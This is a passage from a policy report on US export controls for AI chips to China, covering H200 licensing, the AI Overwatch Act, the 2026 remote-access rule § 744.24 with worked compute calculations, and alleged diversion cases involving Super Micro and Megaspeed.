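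Critics doubt that a Chinese company could refuse if its government wanted the chips for military use, whatever the company had promised an American exporter. The doubt is reasonable, because the rule depends heavily on the buyer to screen its cloud customers, and US officials cannot freely inspect the records. But a ban on H200 sales might have little effect on the military. Many military applications, such as analyzing images or planning logistics, need far fewer chips than training a frontier model does. The military could use Chinese accelerators for these, or download a published model that a civilian company trained. A ban would matter more for military work that needs tens of thousands of chips at once.

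China's import limits have weakened the case for selling it these chips more than they have weakened the case against. The limits prevent the dependence on American chips that the sales are supposed to create, yet China can still import more under the US licenses if its own manufacturers fall short. So far it has imported only a tenth of what the United States has approved for ByteDance and Tencent. The added computing capacity is therefore still small, but the Chinese government has more control than the US government over whether it remains small.

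### The AI Overwatch Act

BIS wrote the January rule without asking for public comments and could change it just as quickly. It could still approve a Blackwell sale to China, because a presumption of denial allows exceptions. The AI Overwatch Act, one of three chip measures in the annual defense bill, would put limits on such sales into law.

The act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. If it became law in December 2026, the ban would last until at least June 2028. If Nvidia's chips keep improving at their past pace, the best chips will by then be about twice as fast as today's, and Nvidia could be asking to sell Blackwell to China as an older generation, as it does now with the H200. The ban would therefore delay China's access to Blackwell without settling whether China should ever have it.

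For weaker chips, lawmakers have proposed different ways to supervise BIS. The original House bill, described in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*, would require the administration to notify Congress before it approves an export to China or five other countries. Congress would then have 30 days to block the export through a joint resolution of disapproval. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, notes that Congress has used the same process for arms sales since 1976.

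That precedent suggests that Congress would seldom block a license. A joint resolution needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto, so a president could usually protect a sale the administration had approved. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Trump vetoed all of them. The review would still delay each license by a month, and lawmakers would learn who was buying the chips, which might have drawn attention to New Matrix's empty office.

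The version that Senator Jim Banks put into the Senate's defense bill in July relies on certifications by the Commerce Department. According to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), which carries a statement from his office, the department would have to certify to Congress that exports of less advanced chips would not reduce US supply, divert foundry capacity, break existing end-user controls or give unauthorized parties remote access. It would also have to require licenses and could not give blanket approvals. The January rule has similar conditions, but the exporter vouches for them instead of the department.

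Shepardson and Freifeld report that the text released on 8 December would give Congress power over advanced chip exports. They don't specify whether this means the House bill's 30-day review, the Senate version's certifications or both. McGuire told them that the legislation would also make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips. *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, quotes a clause that caps shipments of the covered chips to China and Macau at 50 percent of shipments to US customers. It adds that the Commerce Department would have to deny all licenses for the most advanced chips to companies located or registered in countries of concern.

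With that clause, Congress would adopt the January rule's volume cap as well as restrict what BIS can approve. An opponent of all chip sales to China could reasonably object that the act would give H200 exports a stronger legal basis than they have now.

### How it differs from the GAIN AI Act

In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, another Banks proposal, which would have required chipmakers to serve US customers before exporting advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. The bill addressed scarcity, so once every US order had been filled, its main ground for blocking a sale would no longer have applied, however powerful the chip. The AI Overwatch Act also addresses US supply but adds a ban based on what the chip can do, so Blackwell chips could not be exported to China even if there were a surplus.

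Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act from that year's final defense bill after Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it, backed by the White House, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Banks's office points out that the January rule's certification about US supply kept the act's central idea. Nvidia therefore still had to put US customers first when selling to China, but under a rule that the administration can change rather than a statute.

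### Where the defense bill stands

The House passed an earlier version of the defense bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before for the same reason. The narrow vote is therefore weak evidence of how much support chip controls have, and both parties favor them.

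The chip measures also drew opposition. In July, China denounced them as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). In November, Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that Congress should pass the defense bill without measures that would harm the US AI chip industry.

Three export-control bills gained support in early December, when lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of its chips to China. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to let the defense bill include the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment and the Chip Security Act on tracking exported chips. The House's final text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Congress, 2026), contains all three.

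As of 9 December 2026, the House had not voted on that text, though it could do so that week. The Senate would then have to pass it and the president sign it before any of the chip measures became law. The Business Times expected Congress to pass the new controls within days.

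## Chips rented from data centers abroad

A Chinese company can use an AI chip without importing it by renting the chip in another country's data center, sending its work there and downloading the results. BIS began requiring licenses for large arrangements of this kind in November 2026, and the defense bill would oblige the Commerce Department to require them.

### Why controls on shipment left rental open

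Ordinary rental is not an export, reexport or in-country transfer, because the chip does not move or change owners. BIS therefore left such rental outside the EAR in its 2009 and 2014 opinions, and treated software in much the same way. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a foreign customer's use of a program on a US server was not an export if the customer could not download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

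This mattered little while customers could also buy the chips they rented, but after October 2022 they often could not. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware abroad* explains that a Chinese company that could not legally buy a leading Nvidia processor could still rent time on one. The 2023 ownership test kept Chinese companies from installing such chips in their own Malaysian data centers, but they could still rent them in someone else's.

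A discussion in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls* put Malaysia's planned data center growth at about three gigawatts, roughly Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024, and attributed much of it to ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Not all of that power would have gone to AI chips.

BIS had some ways to restrict rental before November 2026. It could attach conditions to a license, and Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that data centers approved as validated end users might have to keep the computing they supplied to countries of concern below a threshold. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) noted that the Trump administration had imposed know-your-customer requirements in individual deals. In May 2025, BIS warned that US persons might need a license to help train an AI model for a company based in an embargoed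 country if they knew the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

Each of these restrictions covered only certain data centers or certain purposes. A Japanese operator that needed no license for its chips could rent all of them to ByteDance for a commercial chatbot.

### Section 744.24 step by step

The November 2026 rule added § 744.24 to the EAR. This section makes rental to Chinese companies a restricted end use, so chip sellers have to consider who will use the chips remotely. Suppose an operator in Manila orders 5,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to an AI developer in Beijing. The Philippines is not one of the countries for which every AI chip needs a license, and the operator has no Chinese parent.

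The seller first checks whether Section 744.24 covers the goods. The section applies to chips under 3A090, computers under 4A090, and related software and technology, but not to high-bandwidth memory sold on its own, so it covers the H100s.

The next test is whether the seller has "knowledge" of the restricted use when it makes the sale. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that the use is highly probable, and BIS can infer it if a company deliberately avoided the facts. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives the example of a company that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the goods. If the seller hears that the Manila operator has a large tenant in Beijing, it has to ask how much capacity the tenant will rent. A seller that asks and receives a convincing lie has probably not broken the rule.

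The seller then compares the volume with the limit of 12 million units of aggregate TPP. The 1,000 H100s meant for the Beijing developer have a combined TPP of 15.8 million, so the sale needs a license. If the operator rented only 700 to Chinese companies, the total would be 11.1 million and § 744.24 would not apply, even though the whole data center is much larger.

Whether an operator must add its Chinese customers' chips together is less clear. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the restricted service in one place as supplying "companies" based in the listed countries and in another as supplying "an entity". On the first reading, two Beijing startups with 400 H100s each would together exceed the limit, while on the second each would be well below it. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how to aggregate. Until BIS clarifies, a cautious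 operator would count all its Chinese customers' chips together.

The limit also applies across "linked data centers", sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the operator rents 500 H100s to Chinese customers in Manila and another 500 in Cebu, they count as 1,000 if the sites are linked, but as two separate amounts below the limit if not. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. An operator can reduce its exposure this way without turning away customers.

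A data center that buys chips for permitted customers can later take on Chinese customers. If it then exceeds the limit, the owner, operator or other party making the transfer needs a license, even if that party had no part in the original sale. The rule treats the new use as an in-country transfer, so the license requirement applies even if the chips don't move.

A chip remains controlled when it is built into a foreign-made product. The EAR normally disregards US content below a minimum share of a foreign product's value, but § 744.24 has no minimum. This makes little difference for an ordinary AI server, because the chips account for much of its value. It matters more for a large system that a foreign company sells as a single product with its own cooling and power equipment, because the chips are a smaller share of the value.

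An American cloud company in Johor also needs a license under § 744.24 to supply ByteDance above the limit, because the exclusion for US-owned buyers applies only to the license requirement for Malaysia and the four other listed countries. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it can approve such a sale, possibly with conditions.

### Recommendation systems and existing customers

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. It says these functions "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption lets TikTok's overseas operations keep renting chips to rank videos.

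The exemption is also hard to police because the same H100 can rank videos or train a language model, and ByteDance does both. Enforcing the rest of § 744.24 requires knowing who rents the chips and how many, but for this exemption an auditor also needs to know what the customer is computing.

Data centers that already supplied Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". That wording suggests that BIS sees future chip shipments as its main leverage over existing services, which involve no new export. Operators that plan to expand therefore have good reason to comply, while those that have all the chips they want have less to lose, at least until they need replacements.

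Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) relays a report, based on three unnamed sources, that some Chinese companies had contacted data center operators about reserving capacity before the rule appeared. A reservation would probably not qualify for the 90 days unless the service had already begun.

### How much computing the limit allows

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so the limit equals about 758 H100s. At $25,000 each, they would cost the operator about $19 million, not counting the servers.

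It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a Blackwell system the size of a large cabinet, holds 72 B300 chips with a TPP of about 56,000 each, or 4 million in total. Three of these systems slightly exceed the limit. But the B300 reaches that TPP only with 4-bit numbers, and developers usually train at higher precision. In 16-bit arithmetic, the 214 B300s that fit under the limit have about the same computing power as 490 H100s. A Chinese customer that trains in 16-bit can get about 50% more computing power under the same limit by renting H100s instead.

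To calculate what a customer could do with this capacity over time, Avellar and Grunewald give a formula:

Compute = peak rate × utilization × seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the share of the peak rate that the chips achieve in practice. At 40 percent, 758 H100s running for ninety days complete:

989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 × 758 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. At the common rule of thumb of twenty tokens per parameter, 2.3 × 10^24 operations would be enough to train a model with about 140 billion parameters on 2.8 trillion tokens. That is about seven times the computing OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

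A closer comparison is DeepSeek-V3, one of the best openly available models when DeepSeek released it in December 2024. The company reported that training took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which compute at the same rate as H100s. The same run would take about five months on 758 chips.

The limit is therefore too low for training a leading model of 2026. A run of 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would take almost thirteen months on 758 chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, like the one xAI built in Memphis, could do in about sixteen hours what those chips do in ninety days. But a developer can still do substantial work with a few hundred chips, such as adapting a model someone else has published, testing new training methods or serving customers. Section 744.24 does not restrict any of these uses below the limit, and better algorithms will make the same 758 chips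 more useful.

### The dispute over earlier deployments

Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. The dispute is probably about what the word "for" means. Since 2023, sellers have needed a license to supply AI chips anywhere "for" a company with a parent in China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control "a logical extension" of that requirement. If a Malaysian operator bought chips to serve a Chinese tenant, one could argue that it bought them "for" the tenant.

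The argument that existing rules already cover rental is plausible when an operator built a hall to ByteDance's specifications and rented all of it to ByteDance. It is weak for a shared cloud, where customers change and nobody knows in advance who will use a particular chip. It also conflicts with BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions. If the existing rules had already covered rental, BIS would have had little need for a new section with a threshold and a 90-day period for existing services.

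The EAR forbids anyone to use, service, finance or resell an item they know was exported in violation of the rules. A finding that old deployments were illegal could therefore affect not only fines for past conduct but also the engineers who maintain a data center and the banks that lend to it. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains that BIS's May 2026 guidance on the ownership test put off a similar problem only temporarily, by letting data centers keep using chips that might be unlicensed.

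### The Remote Access Security Act and the defense bill

Section 744.24 applies only when someone exports, reexports or transfers a chip, so it appears to leave out data centers inside the United States. If an American company in Virginia rents 5,000 H100s to a developer in Beijing, the chips never leave the United States, and the EAR's definition of an in-country transfer covers only transfers within a foreign country.

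The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access to chips under the Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the EAR, where that access threatens US national security or foreign policy. BIS could then require a license for the rental in Virginia, and it would have a firmer legal basis for acting against a foreign data center that bought all its chips years ago. Representative Michael Lawler introduced the bill in the House in April 2025, and Senator David McCormick introduced a Senate version that December. The House passed its bill in January 2026.

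The act would give BIS a power but would not require the agency to use it. The defense bill released on 8 December 2026 would go further. Chris McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the Commerce Department would have to require a license for such access. The department might argue that § 744.24 already meets this obligation.

Even so, a legal duty would make the control harder to abandon. The AI Diffusion Rule lost its force through a press release, and a future administration could treat § 744.24 the same way. It could not as easily drop a license requirement that Congress had ordered, although it could approve most applications.

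### Checking who the customer is

The rule calls for data centers and chip sellers to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in China or another listed country. This is broader than the license test, which depends only on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. A Chinese investor's 30 percent stake would not by itself make a customer Chinese under § 744.24, but the operator should still find out about the stake.

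Avellar and Grunewald describe a more thorough know-your-customer check. A company would collect the customer's registration number, owners, directors, intended use and locations, then compare the names with US sanctions and export control lists. Software that searches corporate filings could look for undisclosed links. Finally, the company would sign a standard form and send it to BIS through an online platform. Avellar and Grunewald designed these steps for chip sellers, but suggest that cloud companies could also compare a customer's declared use with its line of business. For example, a small biology laboratory that rents thousands of chips would deserve a closer look.

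They rate the thorough customer check as moderately effective. They rate the line-of-business check as weak because a determined buyer can set up or acquire a company whose business would justify a large order. Recommendation systems are an even harder case because ByteDance actually runs a huge one, so its line of business fits the exemption whatever it uses its rented chips for.

A customer that passes a check at sign-up could also later be sold to a Chinese company or start reselling its capacity to one. Section 744.24 covers indirect access, so the operator would need to know about its customers' customers too. It could require customers to disclose resales and changes of ownership, and watch for payments or logins that don't match the customer's account. Logins are weak evidence because users can route their traffic through another country.

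The chip's manufacturer could also set a simpler test. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. Revenue is easier to check than computing power, but it is a poor substitute for the legal limit. A cloud company with 50,000 H100s could earn 40 percent of its revenue from Chinese customers and supply them far more than 12 million TPP. A small operator with 500 H100s, all rented to Chinese companies, would fail Nvidia's test while staying within § 744.24.

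### Auditing the computing provided

To check how much computing each customer receives, Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies compile records of the chips assigned to each customer, apply the compute formula and compare the result with the hours they billed. The companies would report the totals twice a year to BIS or an accredited auditor. If a company cannot measure utilization, it could assume a standard value or estimate it from power consumption. Assuming 40 percent utilization gives 2.3 × 10^24 operations for the example above, but the true figure would be 1.7 × 10^24 if utilization was 30 percent and 2.9 × 10^24 if it was 50 percent.

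The proposal predates § 744.24. Its formula gives the total number of operations over a period, while the rule limits TPP, which measures how much capacity a customer has at one time. A customer that rents 3,032 H100s for 22.5 days gets the same total as one that rents 758 for ninety days, but has four times the capacity the rule allows. An audit for § 744.24 therefore has to record the highest number of chips assigned to Chinese customers at any moment. This is easier than calculating total operations because it does not require knowing utilization. But with reports only twice a year, BIS might not learn about a short training run until months after it ended.

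Customers can also spread their work across providers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information to detect this, as banks do to detect fraud. Under the present rule, however, splitting work this way is often legal, because the limit applies to each data center or linked group. A Chinese developer could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without any of them needing a license. Together, the 7,500 chips could complete about 2.3 × 10^25 operations in ninety days.

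Training one model on chips rented from several data centers would be difficult, since chips in different places exchange results slowly. Connecting the sites for this purpose might also turn them into "linked data centers", perhaps without the operators' knowledge. But a developer could easily divide other work among the sites, such as answering users' questions or generating training data. To stop this, BIS would have to limit the total each customer rents across all sites. Operators would then need shared records, because none could see that total alone.

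Such records would reduce privacy. Avellar and Grunewald classify the audits as "relatively invasive", though less so than a physical inspection. Even a bare list of chip numbers and dates can show a competitor when an AI company is preparing a large model. Detailed measurements of how the chips run reveal more, and an auditor might need them to tell a recommendation system from a language model. An operator also has to check customers with no connection to China, because it must confirm that they have none.

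BIS could reduce this burden by asking for only the customer's identity, the type and number of chips and the dates, and by exempting small customers. Providers would still find it difficult to share customer records with each other. The Patriot Act gives legal protection to US banks that exchange information about suspected money laundering, but a cloud company in Manila or Frankfurt would need its own legal basis for giving records to a rival.

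### Whether the rule sends customers to Chinese clouds

Opponents of restricting rental argue that Chinese developers will take their business to domestic cloud companies, which will use the money to improve Chinese chips and software. There are early signs of this shift. Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026) quotes a Reuters report, based on accounts from four people, that the three companies are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives.

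Chinese clouds were already growing quickly, though. Chan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* that Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53 percent in the July to September quarter, before the rule existed. If Chinese chips are slower and in short supply, the extra money will also buy less computing than it did abroad, so the rule would cost American companies some sales but still reduce what Chinese developers can do. If Chinese manufacturers can expand production quickly, the argument against the rule becomes much stronger, because the rule would then give them customers without denying those customers much computing.

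The argument is weaker for customers from other countries. An Indonesian bank can still rent as many Nvidia chips as it likes from an Indonesian or American cloud company. If Malaysian operators lose their Chinese tenants and cancel new data centers, the region would have less capacity, and the bank might choose a Chinese cloud. But the rule restricts Chinese clouds abroad too. If Alibaba rents Nvidia chips from an independent data center in Jakarta to serve Indonesian customers, the limit probably applies, because the data center is supplying a company headquartered in China. Alibaba told investors that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centers worldwide.

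## How controlled chips have reached forbidden buyers

Renting chips abroad was mostly lawful for Chinese companies until November 2026. Some Chinese buyers have also obtained physical chips, usually through a company in a third country that ordered them and sent them on.

### The sales chain and who is liable

Nvidia sells some AI chips directly to the companies that will use them. Others go to server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo, which install them in complete machines. A server builder may sell to a data center directly or through a distributor. Avellar and Grunewald name only three major distributors, TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. These mainly supply resellers, a large group of smaller firms around the world, and rarely deal with end customers. A server can therefore change hands several times before anyone uses it.

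Suppose a reseller in Kuala Lumpur buys a hundred servers from a distributor and ships them to Shenzhen without a license. The reseller has broken US law, even if it has never done business in the United States, because the EAR still applies to the chips. Nvidia, the server builder and the distributor are not responsible unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller intended to divert the servers. A seller must ask questions when a transaction shows warning signs, and it can't escape liability by deliberately remaining ignorant.

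BIS can fine a foreign reseller on its own authority. The Justice Department can try the reseller's managers only after indicting them and, usually, getting another country to extradite them. By then the company may no longer exist. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, describes shell companies that import chips legally, relabel them, ship them to China and disappear. US authorities therefore often cannot reach the companies most liable for resales and can most easily reach companies whose liability is limited.

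### How many chips

Nobody has a count of diverted chips. The best-known estimate comes from a June 2025 report by Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. It puts the number smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide because they worked from press reports and other fragmentary evidence, and had to judge how much smuggling went unreported. If all 140,000 were H100s, their combined TPP would be about 2.2 billion, nearly three times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country over three years.

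A newer estimate, Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. One explanation is that smugglers hid the shipments from Malaysian customs but declared them in China, where a breach of US export rules matters much less. At roughly $35,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 91,000 chips over two years.

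Part of that difference may have an innocent explanation. Customs agencies usually record imports by country of origin, so a server built in Malaysia and sold through Singapore could appear in China's figures without appearing as a Malaysian export to China. Some of the servers may also have contained no AI chips. But the comparison leaves out anything that traveled through other countries or that nobody declared.

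Transformer also cites a Financial Times investigation that found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in three months, or about 29,000 chips at the same price. Tens of thousands of chips a year therefore looks like a fairly safe estimate. The figure of 140,000 is plausible for 2024 but could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

Several larger numbers measure something else:

- CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites an estimate of over a million Nvidia chips reaching China through gray markets since October 2022. These were chips that Nvidia had deliberately weakened, many of which it could lawfully sell there at the time.
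- Tolomia (2026), in *The U.S. is closing a loophole*, relays one unnamed source's figure of "hundreds of thousands" of chips. It refers to the year or so of confusion over the ownership test, when Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries may have bought chips without licenses.
- Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing. Much of the remote access was legal.

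*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. The routes also change. Smugglers started turning to Europe after the United States began requiring licenses for four Southeast Asian countries in November 2026, according to Morales (2026), in *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia*.

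### The Super Micro case

The largest criminal case began in March 2026, when prosecutors in New York charged an outside broker and two people who worked for Super Micro, a California company that builds AI servers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the allegations. Prosecutors say the defendants had a company in Southeast Asia, identified only as "Company-1", order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1, which had them repackaged in unmarked boxes and shipped to China.

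Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department alleges that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. It gives no figure for diversion in any other period, though news reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the amount diverted. At $35,000 per chip, $510 million would be about 14,600 chips, more than the low end of Grunewald and Fist's range for all of 2024.

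Super Micro audited its customer in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the defendants prepared for the audit by filling a rented warehouse with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of machines that had already left for China. They allegedly reused some of the replicas when the Commerce Department inspected. Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report, adds that one defendant, Yih-Shyan Liaw, allegedly pressed Super Micro's compliance staff to "speed up their compliance review" after the staff raised concerns about suspicious purchases.

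On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added a fourth person, Shuwei Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company. The table gives each person's position on 9 December.

| Person | Role, according to prosecutors | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw | Co-founder, director and senior vice president of Super Micro | Pleaded not guilty, awaiting trial |
| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang | General manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office | Fugitive |
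| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun | Outside broker and "fixer" | Pleaded guilty in October 2026 |
| Shuwei "Sam" Shao | Financed orders and coordinated shipments | Fugitive, believed to be in China |

Only Sun's guilt has been established. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that he pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and obstruct justice. His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not prove the case against the others or confirm how much hardware reached China. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says the alleged conduct violated its policies and that it is cooperating.

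### Megaspeed

The December charges also concern Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. Prosecutors allege that the defendants diverted servers for Megaspeed and its customers, among others (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). According to Gulf News, they also allege that Megaspeed presents itself as an ordinary cloud company but helps divert Nvidia technology to China. Shao allegedly paid for servers and used companies he controls to hide whom they were for (Scribner, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, 2026). The Justice Department says one of his companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026).

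Megaspeed itself is not a defendant. It denies wrongdoing, describes its business as lawful and says it is conducting an internal investigation.

Press investigations go further than the charges, though they rely partly on unnamed sources. *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times account that traces the supply back to Aivres, a US affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. The United States put Inspur on the Entity List in March 2023 but left Aivres off it, so Aivres could keep buying from Nvidia. In the year from December 2024, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate imported $4.6 billion of goods from Aivres. The newspaper's sources said many of the chips ended up in China.

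That total does not show how many chips were diverted, because Megaspeed also had a real rental business. But if its ultimate parent was in China, the sales would have needed a license even if every chip had stayed in Malaysia. Nvidia asks large buyers for at least three years of company records and proof that most of their executives and owners are not Chinese nationals. Megaspeed grew out of the overseas arm of a Chinese games company, which may have helped it produce the required records.

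BIS had reason to suspect diversion by late 2024, when its officials found advanced chips still in their boxes at a Megaspeed site in Malaysia. A cloud company earns nothing from uninstalled chips, but they do not prove diversion, since data centers often receive hardware before they are ready to run it. Nvidia did not put Megaspeed on its no-sale list until June 2025.

### What Nvidia said

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". According to prosecutors, half a billion dollars' worth of servers containing Nvidia chips had just gone to China within a few weeks. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had complied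 with export controls.

Huang also told lawmakers that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips, and promised to "get to the bottom" of it. Prosecutors made their allegations about Megaspeed public the following week. The Justice Department says it has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

Huang's earlier statement could have been honest. Nvidia often sells to a server builder and may never see what happens two or three sales later. Its legal position depends on what it knew, so a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to the company, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* reports (Gioino, 2026). Even if Nvidia knew nothing, a seller's lack of evidence is only weak evidence against smuggling, because smugglers take particular care to deceive the seller.

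Sellers' checks can still stop some buyers. In a second case from March 2026, prosecutors charged two US citizens and a Hong Kong national with planning to send servers to China through a Thai company. Nvidia told the trade publication CRN that the would-be smugglers failed its checks and received no chips (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). In a separate Florida case, the U.S. Department of Justice has charged four people over alleged exports of Nvidia chips to China between September 2023 and November 2025.

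### What BIS has to work with

BIS enforces controls on many thousands of products besides AI chips. Its budget was about $191 million in fiscal 2024. The administration has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, which is less than the value of the servers that allegedly left for China in those few weeks of 2025. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the requested amount would fully close the gap between the agency's resources and its duties.

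BIS has stationed only about a dozen export control officers abroad in recent years, and in 2025 a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. An officer who visited two sites a week would need more than a year to see all 117 of Malaysia's approved data center projects. BIS carried out roughly 1,500 checks on end users worldwide in fiscal 2023, but these covered every kind of controlled good.

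Its information is also poor. Avellar and Grunewald call its technology outdated and note that license applications and export filings record what sellers have shipped over time, not what a building contains today. Most buyers aren't required to keep an inventory log, so an inspector may arrive without a reliable list of the chips that should be there.

More money would pay for more visits and better databases, but it would not by itself stop inspectors from mistaking dummy servers for real ones when the count and labels are right.

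### Four failures a check has to detect

- **False buyer.** The company that places the order is acting for someone else. Shao's companies allegedly did this for Megaspeed. CSIS cites an allegation that Huawei did it on a larger scale by obtaining more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. To catch a false buyer, someone has to find out who is paying and who will control the chips.
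- **False destination.** The paperwork gives one place and the chips go to another, as prosecutors say happened with Company-1's servers. The seller's records look complete, so the evidence has to come from the hardware or from someone at the site.
- **Later resale.** The buyer is genuine and installs the chips where it said it would, then sells them a year later, perhaps because it has gone bankrupt or can get a better price in China. Every answer it gave at the time of sale was true. Only a check that someone repeats after delivery can detect this.
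- **False use.** The chips stay with the approved buyer in the approved place but do forbidden work, such as training a model for a Chinese military customer or supplying Chinese companies above the legal limit. No shipment takes place, so customs records are no help. An inspector who confirms that a server is still in Johor has not learned whose work it is running.

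## What sellers and chipmakers report, and who checks it

Most of what BIS knows about an exported chip comes from the companies that made, sold or shipped it. Some of these companies have to file reports, while others only have to keep records in case BIS asks for them. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed further steps, most of which would have someone other than the seller check what the seller tells BIS.

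### Export filings

Before goods leave the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder enters the shipment in the Automated Export System, a government database. The entry lists the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the type, quantity and value of the goods, and the license or exception that covers them. BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs officers can read these entries, but the government does not publish them, for what Avellar and Grunewald describe as commercial and national security reasons.

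An entry records only what the exporter declares. BIS can search the database for odd patterns, such as a new company that receives thousands of servers, but a sale to a well-prepared front company looks like any other sale.

The database also covers only goods that leave the United States. An accelerator can go from a factory in Taiwan to a nearby server builder and then to Malaysia without anyone filing a US export declaration. The EAR applies to these shipments too, but the evidence is in the companies' own files, which they have to keep for five years. BIS can usually get those files from Nvidia but has a much harder time getting them from a reseller in Kuala Lumpur.

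### Know-your-customer guidance

BIS publishes guidance on how sellers should check their customers. It lists "red flags", signs that a buyer may not be who it claims to be or may not plan to use the goods as stated. Examples include an order that does not match the buyer's needs and a configuration that does not suit the declared location, such as servers with the wrong power supplies for the country. A seller who notices a red flag has to look into it before shipping.

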